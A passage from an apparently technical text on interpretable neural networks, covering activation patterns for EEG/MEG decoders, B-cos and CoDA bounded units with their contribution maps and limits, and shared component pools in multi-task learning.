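where ∗ again stands for convolution. The frozen filters of xEEGNet play the part of h in that network. In other designs, training sets both w and h, and each filter adapts to what the other already removes.

Petrosyan, Sinkin and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and interpreting cortical signals with a compact convolutional neural network*, derived a pattern that takes this into account. They pass every sensor's recording through the branch's own temporal filter, compute the covariance matrix Σ_h of the result, and multiply:

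pattern ∝ Σ_h w

A slow drift at one sensor shows why the temporal filter matters. Suppose that s and d in the two-sensor example are rhythms near 10 hertz, and that sensor 2 also has a drift with a variance of 9. The temporal filter passes only frequencies near 10 hertz and removes the drift. The spatial filter then only has to cancel d, so (1, −1) is still the best choice. With the covariance of the filtered data, the pattern is (1, 0), as before. With the covariance of the raw data, in which sensor 2 has a variance of 10, it would be

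(2 − 1, 1 − 10) = (1, −9)

This places the signal almost entirely at sensor 2, the only sensor that doesn't contain it. The error arises because the raw covariance includes a disturbance that the spatial filter did not have to remove.

The temporal filter needs the same treatment. Its frequency response shows which frequencies the branch lets through, and this may differ from the source's spectrum. Suppose a source is equally strong at 8 and 12 hertz, and the spatial filter also lets through a disturbance with three times the source's power at 12 hertz. The temporal filter that minimizes squared error passes the 8 hertz wave unchanged and reduces the 12 hertz wave to a quarter of its amplitude. An engineer who looked only at this response would wrongly conclude that the source is mainly an 8 hertz rhythm.

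The correction is to multiply the temporal filter by the covariance between successive samples of the spatially filtered signal. For a long filter, this amounts to multiplying its response at each frequency by the signal's power there. That gives 1 × 1 at 8 hertz and ¼ × 4 at 12 hertz, so the two rhythms correctly come out equally strong. The peaks of a trained filter bank call for the same caution, because a low response in some band may reflect noise in that band rather than a weak source.

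### Speech decoding from magnetic fields

*Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech* (Semenkov, Kleeva and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a much harder task. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. The network receives three seconds of MEG from a person listening to a story and has to pick out the matching three seconds of audio from 1,005 candidates. The recordings come from 27 people and total about 49 hours. Alexei Ossadtchi is an author of both this study and the one by Petrosyan and colleagues, so this is not an independent test of the method.

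The network has 25 branches, each connected to the 208 sensors by three linear steps. Multiplied together, these steps amount to a single spatial filter, so a pattern can still be computed. The last step has separate weights for each person, because heads differ in shape and position. The temporal filters are the same for everyone and cover 150 milliseconds. Two blocks of ordinary convolutional layers follow, and training makes their output resemble a pretrained speech network's numerical summary of the audio.

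Over six training runs, the network ranked the correct audio first in 39.75 percent of cases on average, with a spread of 0.34 points between runs, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. The network has 486,619 trainable parameters. Semenkov and colleagues also trained a version with 270 branches and a deeper decoder, which was almost 15 times as large and scored 3.6 points lower, so the limit to 25 branches evidently did not hurt accuracy here.

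They suggest using the smallest number of branches that reaches maximum accuracy to estimate the number of brain sources involved. This gives a rough estimate at best, because accuracy levelled off somewhere between 10 and 25 branches. A network with 15 branches scored 39.5 percent, half a percentage point less than one with 25.

To locate the sources, Semenkov and colleagues computed a pattern for each branch and person, 675 in all, and projected them onto a template brain. They then grouped patterns that were similar in both location and frequency content. The largest groups lie along the upper part of the temporal lobe on both sides, where the auditory cortex is. Others extend towards the parietal lobe, and a smaller group is in the left frontal lobe. They also used a separate method, fitting a few point-like sources to the ten main patterns, and again found sources in the auditory cortex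 on both sides, along with others in the frontal and medial temporal lobes.

Listening to speech is expected to activate the auditory cortex, so finding activity there supports the method more than it adds to neuroscience. The finer locations are less certain. Only six participants had brain scans good enough to model their own heads, and Semenkov and colleagues decline to assign individual groups to named areas because the error from using a template head model may exceed the distance between neighbouring areas.

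Before computing the patterns, they also subtracted each temporal filter's mean so that the filter no longer responded to a constant signal. The network made its predictions with the original filters. If an original filter passed a lot of very slow activity, its map describes a somewhat different branch from the one the decoder received.

The frequency results need similar care. Branches in the left hemisphere had a second, weaker peak at 13.3 hertz that was missing on the right. Filters of 150 milliseconds can only distinguish frequencies about 6.7 hertz apart, so this peak covers only a single step of the frequency scale. Semenkov and colleagues have not yet checked whether the peak recurs across people.

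### Replacing pieces of the recording

The patterns show where a branch's signal comes from, but not which aspects of the speech the network uses. To find out, Semenkov and colleagues replaced pieces of the MEG recordings and measured how far the correct audio fell in the ranking of 1,005 candidates.

The vowel test replaced the MEG for each vowel in a segment with other MEG from the same person and session. The replacement came from other vowels in one version and from consonants in the other. Both versions damage the recording in the same way, so any difference between their results should come from what distinguishes vowels from consonants. The correct audio ranked 38.7 places lower on average with MEG from consonants than with MEG from other vowels.

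They tested 19 features of the speech in this way, and 15 had a reliable effect in the expected direction. Silence had the largest effect, at 75.6 places, followed by loud sound at 60.8. Sudden changes in the sound had a slightly smaller effect than vowels, at 36.2. Words that were surprising in their context had an effect of 7.3 places, and the start of a word had an effect of only 1.0. The same 15 features had reliable effects in all six trained networks.

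These numbers show that much of the network's success comes from basic properties of the sound, and not only from the words or their meaning. They can't be used to rank the features by importance, because a long silence replaces much more of the recording than the start of a word does, and because the features overlap, since a loud moment is often a vowel.

In one of the four exceptions, replacing the MEG clearly improved the ranking, by 17.8 places. The original MEG came from lists of words in random order, and its replacement came from ordinary narrative. Semenkov and colleagues suggest that the brain follows speech less closely when the speech has no sentence structure, which would explain why MEG from the word lists contains less information about the audio.

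However, the replacement test changes all 208 sensors together, so it cannot connect any of these features to a location in the brain. The branches from auditory cortex probably carry the information about vowels and loudness, but Semenkov and colleagues did not report silencing individual branches to see which effects disappear.

### Spatial filters that lose their shape

Training doesn't always produce filters with a recognisable location. In *KDHNet*, He, Wang and Wu (2026) started with a spatial filter that had one, but it disappeared during training. Their network identifies which of several flickering targets a person is looking at. Each target flickers at its own frequency, and the brain responds at that frequency, most strongly at the back of the head.

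KDHNet splits the EEG into three frequency bands and then applies two spatial stages. The first has a filter W for each band, which He and colleagues compute directly from the training data instead of learning it step by step:

W = argmax tr(WᵀS_b W) / tr(Wᵀ(S_w + εI)W)

S_b measures how much the average recordings for different targets differ, S_w measures how much recordings for the same target vary, and ε is a small constant. The filter therefore favours combinations of electrodes that separate the targets. The second stage favours combinations whose signals are similar each time the person looks at the same target. A Transformer, a network built around attention, produces the final classification. Training adjusts the second stage and the Transformer but keeps the first stage fixed.

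He and colleagues then tried other ways to handle the first stage. They used three public data sets with 10, 35 and 70 people, and trained a separate network for each person on a few one-second recordings per target. The table gives the percentage of targets that the networks identified correctly.

| First spatial stage | 12 targets, 10 people | 40 targets, 35 people | 40 targets, 70 people | Mean |
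|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed, then frozen | 95.4 | 91.8 | 70.8 | 86.0 |
| Computed, then trained | 64.8 | 37.0 | 24.1 | 42.0 |
| Random, then trained | 79.5 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 66.3 |
| Removed | 95.2 | 92.1 | 70.2 | 85.8 |

On the data set with 35 people, the frozen filter had its largest weights on electrodes near the middle of the back of the head. When the filter was trained together with the rest of the network, the average filter became diffuse. Its median cosine similarity to the original was 0.00, on a scale where 1 means the same shape and 0 means unrelated. He and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to this loss of focus.

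Accuracy clearly fell, but the maps are weaker evidence than they appear because they show filter weights, not patterns. As in the two-sensor case, a filter with weights all over the head can still extract a signal from one place if it uses the other electrodes to cancel noise. He et al. also averaged the maps over 35 people. If the filters differed between people, the average could look diffuse even though no individual filter was. Multiplying each trained filter by the covariance of that person's data in the same band would show whether the source had disappeared.

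After training, the computed filter did much worse than the random one, which suggests a problem with the training procedure. If the data favoured diffuse filters, both should have ended up about equally good. Removing the stage lowered the score by only 0.2 points on average, so the network did not need the focused filter. The filter's location shows only where the flicker response is easy to separate, which researchers already knew, not what the trained layers use.

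The MEG study is compatible with this result. Semenkov and colleagues trained one network on 49 hours of recordings, whereas He and colleagues had a few short recordings per target for each network. With so little data, many filters probably fit the training examples equally well, so a filter computed from a formula is the safer choice.

### When a pattern locates a source

A pattern shows how a source appears at the sensors only if the sensors record a weighted sum of the sources, with weights that stay the same over time. For MEG and EEG, the physics of electric and magnetic fields guarantees such a sum if the head stays still. This assumption is doubtful for the motor, because heat takes time to reach the temperature sensor. A wave of activity that travels across the cortex is also a problem, because it moves and a single branch has only one set of spatial weights.

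The calculation also assumes that the noise is uncorrelated with the signal. If s and d in the two-sensor example have a correlation of 0.5, the filter (1, −1) still recovers s perfectly, but its pattern becomes

(3 − 1.5, 1.5 − 1) = (1.5, 0.5)

and sensor 2 seems to contain some of the signal. A poor filter can produce exactly the same pattern. With uncorrelated noise, the filter (1, −0.5) cancels only half of the disturbance, and its pattern is also (1.5, 0.5). The pattern alone can't reveal which of the two happened.

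In speech experiments, this assumption may fail because a listener's eye movements and heartbeat partly follow the story. Semenkov and colleagues therefore removed both from the recordings before training. Sources inside the brain cause the same problem. The left and right auditory cortices respond to the same sounds, so a branch that perfectly isolates the left one can still have a pattern that shows both. The factor Σ_ŝ⁻¹ in the formula by Haufe and colleagues corrects for this if other filters extract the correlated sources, but the calculation for a single branch leaves this factor out.

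The filter must also extract something meaningful, because the formula returns a map for any filter. do Carmo and Nagarajan (2026), in *Functional Connectivity-Guided Band Selection for Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces*, computed patterns for people imagining movements of the left or right hand. For one person, whose imagined movements the classifier always identified correctly, the patterns in the 8 to 12 hertz band were concentrated over the area that controls the opposite hand. For another, the classifier was right only 40 percent of the time, worse than guessing, but the procedure still produced maps, with activity scattered over both sides of the head.

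Going from the sensors to a place in the brain also requires a correct head model, which specifies how activity at each point of the cortex would appear at every sensor. Even a perfect model leaves the location open, because a brain model has thousands of possible source positions and the MEG system had only 208 sensors. Many arrangements of sources would produce the same pattern. Semenkov and colleagues used a standard method that prefers the arrangement with the least total activity:

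source map = Gᵀ(GGᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹ × pattern

where G is the head model and λ controls how closely the map has to reproduce the pattern. This preference tends to spread a small source over a wider area. Errors in G shift the map without affecting the network's accuracy, since the network never uses G.

All of this applies only to the linear part of the network, before the first nonlinearity. Later layers still combine useful and distracting inputs, and a covariance matrix can't undo a nonlinear step. Networks with bounded units instead handle distracting inputs by favouring weights that line up with the input itself.

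## Units with bounded outputs

In an ordinary layer, training can raise a unit's output by making its weights larger. The weights may also look nothing like the input, as with the filter (1, −1) that isolates a bearing fault by cancelling load. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) replace this unit with one whose output has an upper limit, which it can reach only if its weights resemble the input. They also design the unit so that a network's own calculation divides each output exactly among the inputs.

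### The B-cos unit

Without its constant term, an ordinary unit computes the dot product of its weights and its input before any nonlinear function:

w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares), and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between x and w when drawn as arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

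The B-cos unit rescales the weights to length 1, which gives ŵ, and multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine:

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The engineer chooses the number B, often 2. Because ŵ has length 1, its dot product with x equals ‖x‖ cos(x, ŵ), so the output is

‖x‖ × |cos(x, ŵ)|^B × (the sign of the cosine)

Because a cosine never exceeds 1, the output never exceeds ‖x‖, and it reaches ‖x‖ only when the weights point in the same direction as the input. This limit grows with the input's norm, unlike the fixed limits of a tanh output.

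If the motor's two sensors read 3 and 4, the input has length 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so with B = 2 it outputs 1.8. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input and outputs 5.

A larger B reduces the output of poorly aligned units. The table gives the output as a share of its maximum.

| Angle between weights and input | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 2.5 |
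|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30° | 87% | 75% | 70% |
| 60° | 50% | 25% | 18% |

The unit is linear when B = 1 and nonlinear for any larger B, so a network of units with B > 1 can learn nonlinear relationships without a separate nonlinear function after each layer.

### Why a limit pulls the weights towards the data

Suppose training rewards a single unit for large outputs on a set of inputs. Training can't increase the length of the unit's weight vector, so it can only change the vector's direction. For one input, the best direction is that of the input itself. For many inputs, the best direction mostly follows whatever pattern they share, because their random differences point in all directions and no single set of weights can line up with them all.

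Böhle and colleagues train their classifiers with binary cross-entropy, an error measure that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Each class has its own output, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability. Training reduces the error by raising the output of the correct class and lowering the others. The more common softmax loss depends only on differences between the outputs, so a network can make it small without a large output for the correct class.

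The motor example shows which weights this pressure favours. When a faulty motor under load gives readings of 4 and 3, the cancelling filter (1, −1) is almost at right angles to the input, with a cosine of 0.14. With B = 2, it outputs only 0.1 out of a possible 5, while weights of (0.8, 0.6) output the full 5. But those weights also output 4.2 for a healthy motor under the same load, with readings of 3 and 3. The aligned unit therefore responds mainly to load, and the network needs other units to separate load from damage.

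Böhle and colleagues illustrate the same effect with clusters of points. They train one unit to recognise the same cluster in two tasks that differ in the other points. The best weights differ greatly between the tasks when B = 1, but point towards the cluster in both when B is large. They count this as an advantage because the weights become a picture of what the unit recognises. For an engineer it also has a drawback, because a picture of a faulty motor includes everything faulty motors share with healthy ones.

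The same argument applies to whole networks, though less strictly. A network reaches its maximum output only if every unit reaches its maximum. Units in a dense layer all receive the same input, so they would all need the same weights, which would make the layer useless. The limit therefore explains which way training pushes the weights but doesn't guarantee how far they move.

### CoDA Nets, the forerunner

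The idea of a bounded unit comes from an earlier network by the same researchers. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, introduced CoDA Nets, in which each unit computes new weights for every input:

output = w(x) · x, where w(x) = u/‖u‖ and u = PQx + b

P and Q are trained matrices and b is a trained list of constants. Dividing by ‖u‖ gives the weights a length of 1, so the output again cannot exceed ‖x‖.

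If P and Q were unrestricted, the unit could copy any input into its weights and reach the limit every time. Böhle and colleagues prevent this by making the matrices narrow, so that their product can respond to only r independent patterns. They tested this on 3,072 noisy copies of three handwritten digits. After they trained a unit with r = 3 to produce large outputs, the eigenvectors of PQ (the directions that the matrix stretches without turning) showed the three digits without the noise. This clearly shows that a bounded unit picks up recurring patterns, although the test had no classes to tell apart.

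In classification, training can soon do little to improve the alignment of the weights, because the error hardly changes once the outputs are large enough for confident predictions. Böhle and colleagues therefore divide the outputs by a number T, called the temperature, before computing probabilities. A probability of 95 percent requires a value of about 2.9 after the division, so the network has to produce about 29 if T is 10 and about 2,900 if T is 1,000.

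On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, raising T from 10 to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 93.6 to 93.2 percent but made the network better at indicating which part of an image supported a class. ResNet-56, a standard network, scores 93.0 percent. CoDA Nets took much longer to train than ordinary networks, and Böhle and colleagues had no results for the full ImageNet, the usual large test with 1,000 classes.

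*Optimising for Interpretability* (2021) combined CoDA layers with conventional ones, so the decomposition starts from the features that the conventional layers produce. The B-cos unit is more compatible with existing designs. It uses ordinary trained weights, so it can replace their units one for one.

### One matrix for the whole network

A B-cos unit multiplies its input by the weights |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) ŵ. These depend on the input, but once the input is given they are just numbers. A layer of such units therefore multiplies its input by a matrix, and a network multiplies by one matrix after another:

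f(x) = W_L · … · W₂ · W₁ · x = W(x) · x

The product W(x) is the network's dynamic linear map. It is a matrix that differs for each input and gives the exact output when multiplied by that input. The contribution of element i of the input to an output is the element's value times entry i in that output's row of W(x), and these contributions sum to the output.

Take two layers with B = 2 and the input (3, 4). The first layer has two units, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosines are 0.6 and 0.8, so the layer outputs 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The second layer has one unit with weights (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.991 with (1.8, 3.2). Multiplying along each path gives the contributions

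first input: 0.991 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 3 = 1.07

second input: 0.991 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.54

which add up to the network's output of 3.61. For an image, plotting the contributions at their pixels gives a contribution map.

ReLU networks also have such a map, apart from their bias terms, but Böhle and colleagues note that people generally find those maps hard to interpret. The alignment pressure is meant to make the map interpretable.

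Other common parts of a network can be included in the product. An attention layer multiplies its items by weights that depend on the input. A normalisation layer divides by a standard deviation, which is fixed for a given input.

### Keeping constants out of the output

Constant terms, called biases, break the exact sum. A network with biases computes

f(x) = W(x) · x + b(x)

and the map says nothing about b(x). Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, measured how much this matters in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. In some of them, b(x) accounted for most of the gap between the two highest-scoring classes, so a map of the pixels would have left out most of the reason for the decision. They therefore remove the biases from every layer, including the normalisation layers.

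Some networks learned a way around this during training. In one B-cos network, the image border acted as a bias by contributing strongly to every class, and features of the object then lowered the scores of the wrong classes. The map correctly highlighted the border, but this did little to explain why the network predicted a particular animal.

Böhle and colleagues' colour encoding may make such a substitute easy to build. A black pixel normally has the value zero, so it could never contribute anything. To avoid this, they give the network both r and 1 − r for each colour value r. The two always add up to 1, so the network can get a constant at every pixel by adding them.

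To fix this, they changed the training targets. A fixed constant of log(1/(C − 1)), where C is the number of classes, makes an output of zero correspond to a probability of 1/C. They set the target for every wrong class to 1/C instead of zero. With 1,000 classes, an output of zero means a probability of 0.1 percent, which equals the target for a wrong class, so training does not push its score lower. After this change, the contributions concentrated on the object.

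Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with attention, are an exception to the exact sum. Böhle and colleagues kept the learned numbers that encode each patch's position, and these also contribute to the output, so the pixel contributions don't add up to all of it.

### Accuracy and localisation on images

Böhle and colleagues converted 11 standard image networks to B-cos units and trained them on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.0 percentage points. Much of the loss seems to come from removing the biases, since nine of the 11 B-cos networks did better than ordinary networks trained without biases.

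They tested the contribution maps with the grid pointing game, which they had introduced with CoDA Nets. The game arranges nine images of different classes in a three-by-three grid. For each class, the score is the share of positive contributions that falls on the image of that class. A map that spreads its contributions at random scores 11 percent.

They compared the maps with several post-hoc methods, including integrated gradients, which averages the output's sensitivity to each pixel along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. The ConvNeXt-Tiny network in the table had a longer training schedule than the others.

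| Network | Accuracy | Change from ordinary version | Localisation, B-cos map | Localisation, integrated gradients on same network | Localisation, integrated gradients on ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | −0.8 | 92.1% | 50.9% | 23.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.6% | −2.0 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 27.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |

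The B-cos maps score highest by a wide margin, but the test has limits. It uses only images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence, and it assumes that the network relies on the right image for each class. If the network takes some evidence for "cat" from a furry dog in the next cell, an accurate map will show this and lose points, as Böhle and colleagues acknowledge. A map can also score 100 percent without distinguishing the cat from the carpet beneath it.

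The best evidence that alignment matters is a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which only B changed. Raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 clearly improved localisation but lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 92.4 percent.

Small vision transformers lost more accuracy on ImageNet, with the smallest dropping 10.3 points and the largest only 0.7. On two-by-two grids, where a random map scores 25 percent, the largest transformer's map scored 74.0 percent. Adding four convolutional layers in front of the transformer raised this to 87.3 percent. Böhle and colleagues suggest that without these layers, the first attention layers mix patches that look alike but are unrelated.

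### Converting networks that are already trained

Training a large network from scratch just to obtain a contribution map takes a lot of compute, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, start from a trained network. They first rewrite its input layer to accept the doubled colour channels, replacing each weight w with w/2 for the original channel and −w/2 for its counterpart. This leaves the output unchanged after the usual normalisation of the colours. They then set B to 2, delete the biases and continue training.

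Removing the biases greatly improved localisation. For the small network ResNet-18, it was 21.4 percent before conversion, 47.2 percent after a conversion that kept the biases and 87.6 percent after one that removed them. Accuracy was about the same in both converted versions.

Arya and colleagues left out the step that rescales the weights to length 1. They point out that a normalisation layer cancels any change in the overall size of the preceding layer's output, so the length of that layer's weights makes no difference. The same is true of the large B-cos networks that Böhle and colleagues trained in 2023, which also contain normalisation layers. This weakens the original explanation somewhat, because a strict upper limit can't be what makes the maps readable in a normalised network. The cosine factor remains as an explanation, since it still favours well-aligned units over poorly aligned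 ones.

Arya and colleagues converted 12 networks to B-cos networks, and five became more accurate than the originals. Some of that gain may come from the additional training. On average, the converted networks scored 2.5 points higher than B-cos networks trained from scratch. Ten of the 12 reached the accuracy of their from-scratch counterparts, about five times faster on average. The strongest original network, a ResNet-50 with improved training, fell from 80.9 to 77.3 percent accuracy after conversion.

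They also converted CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP compares a weighted sum of features from many positions in an image with a phrase such as "a photo of a cow". The contribution map for this comparison was spread over much of the image, while the map for the single best-matching position was concentrated on the object. Both maps are exact but decompose different outputs, so a contribution map needs to be labeled with the output it explains.

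### Language models

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, applied the conversion to BERT and two related language models. Each token, a word or piece of a word, enters the model as a list of numbers, and its contribution is the sum of theirs. They used a B of 1.5, removed the biases and trained each model directly on its final task. The tasks were identifying the topic of a news item, the sentiment of a film review and hate speech in online posts. BERT's accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point on news and hate speech, and by 4.2 points on film reviews.

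They evaluated the explanations in two ways. First, they masked the tokens with the largest contributions, from 10 to 90 percent of the text, and measured the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. Second, they joined texts from different classes and measured the share of positive contributions that fell on the text of the class being explained, with 50 percent expected by chance. The table compares the B-cos map with the best post-hoc method in each column.

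| Explanation | Drop, news | Drop, reviews | Drop, hate speech | Right text, news | Right text, reviews | Right text, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos map | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 | 87.9% | 70.3% | 77.6% |
| Best post-hoc method, same model | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 | 79.3% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 | 84.5% | 71.3% | 67.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that B-cos explanations are consistently more faithful than post-hoc ones from either model. The results almost fully support this, but on joined film reviews the best method on ordinary BERT was one point ahead. Comparisons within a model are also more informative than those between models, because one model may react more strongly to masked text than another.

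### An exact sum that doesn't predict a change

The masking test is necessary because a contribution map can be exact and still give a false idea of what would happen if an input changed. One unit is enough to show this. With weights (1, 0), input (3, 4) and B = 2, the output is 1.8. The dynamic weights are 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), so the contributions are

0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0 × 4 = 0

The second input affects the output even though its weight is zero. If it drops from 4 to 0, the input vector becomes (3, 0), which points in the same direction as the weights, and the output rises from 1.8 to 3. In the motor example, cooling the motor would raise the output of a unit that has no weight on temperature.

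The reason is that the second input affects the angle. For B = 2 and a positive dot product, the output can be written as

(ŵ · x)² / ‖x‖

and the length ‖x‖ includes every input, whatever its weight. The contribution map folds this effect into the number 0.6, treats that number as given, and credits the whole product to the first input.

An exact sum is in fact a weak requirement, since many sets of contributions satisfy it. Another set comes from multiplying each input by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input:

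first input: 0.984 × 3 = 2.95

second input: −0.288 × 4 = −1.15

These also add up to 1.8. The negative sign correctly indicates that the second input lowers the output. Integrated gradients with a reference input of zero gives the same pair, because this unit's gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input.

| Method | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic linear map | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
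| Gradient times input | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |
| Drop in output when one input is set to zero | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

Gradients do not generally explain B-cos networks better than the B-cos map does. In Wang and colleagues' masking test on the B-cos version of BERT, masking tokens chosen by the map lowered the predicted probability on news by 64.2 points, compared with 26.9 points for tokens chosen by gradient times input. This suggests that the map usually picks out inputs that matter in this trained model, although the one-unit example shows how it can fail.

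The example also shows that bounded units don't guarantee which sensors the output depends on. A sensor with a weight of zero has no effect on an ordinary unit's output, but it still affects a bounded unit's output through the length of the input. To exclude temperature, an engineer has to remove it from the input before the unit computes the length.

### The claim that the maps satisfy a sensitivity axiom

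Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, argue that B-cos contributions meet six formal requirements for a faithful explanation. One of these, sensitivity, requires that an input have a nonzero contribution if changing it alone changes the output. The second input of the unit above seems to be a counterexample.

Their proof holds the matrix W(x) fixed while one input changes. The contributions of the other inputs would then stay the same, so any change in the output would have to come from the changed input, whose contribution would be nonzero before or after the change. In the example, however, the second input contributes zero both times, while the first input's contribution rises from 1.8 to 3, because the matrix changed along with the input. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the matrix varies between inputs, but argue that it is constant for the purpose of explaining a single input.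 That is true, but the axiom is about what happens when the input changes.

Whether the axiom holds depends on the baseline, which is the reference input compared with the actual input. The proof doesn't specify one. If the baseline is zero everywhere, a B-cos network without biases satisfies the axiom. An input that differs from this baseline in one place has only one nonzero value, and that value must account for the whole output because the contributions sum to it. But the axiom fails if the baseline is (3, 0) and the input is (3, 4). The zero-baseline case never arises for an image in the usual B-cos encoding, because r and 1 − r can't both be zero.

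The proof of implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with identical outputs for every input should have identical contributions, has a similar gap. Equal outputs don't imply equal matrices, as Wolf and colleagues infer they do. For example, the unit's dynamic weights (0.6, 0) and its gradient (0.984, −0.288) both reproduce its output, and the same holds for every other input.

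Wolf and colleagues also tested their explanations by changing images, which is better evidence. They used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated images of 50 bird species, each defined by its beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A program can cleanly delete or replace any of these parts. One check deletes the parts that an explanation marks as important, which should change the classification. Another keeps those parts and deletes the rest, which should leave the classification unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, SIC scored 0.96 on the first check and 0.98 on the second, while an ordinary B-cos network scored 0.94 and 0.88.

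A third test deletes one part at a time and compares the effect with the part's contribution. SIC scored only 0.72, the B-cos network 0.69, and BagNet, which classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, 0.76. The maps were better at finding the important parts than at ranking their effects. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the scores may be low because a large part collects more contributions than a small one. Another possible reason, illustrated by the one-unit example, is that deleting a part also changes the matrix that assigned the contributions.

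### Sensor readings in place of pixels

Böhle, Arya, Wolf and their colleagues tested only on images, and Wang and colleagues tested only on text. Their accuracy and localisation results don't necessarily apply to vibration or temperature data, because sensor data raise a problem that images mostly avoid.

The colour values of an image all lie on the same scale from 0 to 1, but a motor's sensors use different units of measurement, and the choice of these changes the angle between the input and the weights. Suppose the temperature reading of 4 stands for 40 degrees above the surroundings. If an engineer enters it as 40 instead of 4, the input becomes (3, 40), and the output of the unit with weights (1, 0) falls from 1.8 to 0.22, although the motor has not changed. In an ordinary layer, training could compensate by making the temperature weight ten times smaller. That does not help here, because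 the weight is already zero and the temperature still dominates the length of the input.

The zero point also matters, because a reading of zero always contributes zero. A sensor reading 0 °C could never contribute to an alarm. Subtracting the average temperature moves the problem to motors at that average. The doubled encoding for colours, which would pair each rescaled reading r with 1 − r, could help, but it would also give the network the same convenient constant. An engineer would have to fix the scale and zero point of every sensor before training and treat them as part of the explanation.

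### Where the evidence is and what it is

A contribution map of a photograph can show that a dog's head counted in favour of its breed, but not whether the network responded to the shape of the ears, the colour of the fur or a collar common in that breed's training photographs.

Böhle and colleagues partly answer this by drawing the weights as images. The doubled channels let them translate a row of W(x) back into colours, and because the weights align with the image, the result often resembles the object. They can do the same for an intermediate feature, using only the layers up to that point. In a B-cos version of DenseNet-121, they examined features that contributed strongly to the network's decisions and found some that seemed specific to bicycle wheels, red bird beaks or faces with headgear.

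They based these labels on the images that activated each feature most strongly. Those images don't show what a feature does when it is only moderately active, which may account for most of its use. A feature that peaks on red beaks might also respond weakly to many other small red things. The contribution map would locate each of them correctly, but the label would be too narrow.

SIC instead compares each new image with training examples. A B-cos network condenses the image into 128 numbers, and the score for a class depends on how similar these are to the numbers for a few training images of that class (three in these experiments). The explanation includes those training images and their contribution maps. SIC was about as accurate as ordinary networks on everyday objects and chest X-rays, but less accurate on 120 dog breeds, at 83.5 percent compared with 87.2.

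The examples can reveal things that a single map would miss. One training image for the class "TV/monitor" had high contributions from the keyboard in front of the screen, which suggests that the network had learned to use keyboards as evidence of a monitor. The network also barely recognised a cat with only one eye in view. The example images for cats had strong contributions from the eyes, so Wolf and colleagues infer that the network responds to a pair of eyes. The inference is plausible but rests on their reading of the maps. Covering one eye in photographs of other cats would test it directly.

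## Component pools shared across tasks

Suppose the motor's network must raise an alarm when a bearing is faulty, estimate the load, and predict how fast the motor wears out. If each task had its own network, an engineer would know which parts served which task, but a task with few records could learn nothing from the others. A component pool is a set of learned parts that all the tasks share, and each task combines them with its own weights. After training, the engineer can look up the weights and may take them as a record of which parts each task uses.

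### Tasks as combinations of basis tasks

The simplest pool consists of linear models. Kumar and Daumé III (2012), in *Learning Task Grouping and Overlap in Multi-Task Learning*, give each task a list of input weights, a_t, and build the list from the pool:

a_t = L s_t

The matrix L has one row for each input and one column for each component, and s_t contains task t's weights for the components. Each column of L is a set of input weights that could serve as a task by itself, so Kumar and Daumé III call it a basis task.

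As before, let vibration = fault + load and temperature = load. The pool could then contain a fault component (1, −1), which subtracts temperature from vibration, and a load component (0, 1), which reads the temperature. If wear is twice the fault plus the load, the three tasks are

alarm: (1, −1) = 1 · (1, −1) + 0 · (0, 1)

load estimate: (0, 1) = 0 · (1, −1) + 1 · (0, 1)

wear: (2, −1) = 2 · (1, −1) + 1 · (0, 1)

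The method favours sparse weights, so most entries of s_t are zero. Two tasks share a component only if both have a nonzero weight for it. Here, wear shares one component with the alarm and the other with the load estimate, while the alarm and the load estimate share none. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) contrasts this with an earlier method that sorts tasks into separate groups, which would have to put wear in one group or the other. Kumar and Daumé III report that their method outperformed competing ones on four data sets.

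### Different pools for the same tasks

The weights mean little without the components, and the tasks do not determine the components. Take any matrix M that has an inverse, and replace L with LM and s_t with M⁻¹s_t. Then

(LM)(M⁻¹s_t) = L s_t = a_t

Each task has the same input weights with either pool, so it makes the same predictions on every possible input, and no amount of data can distinguish the two pools.

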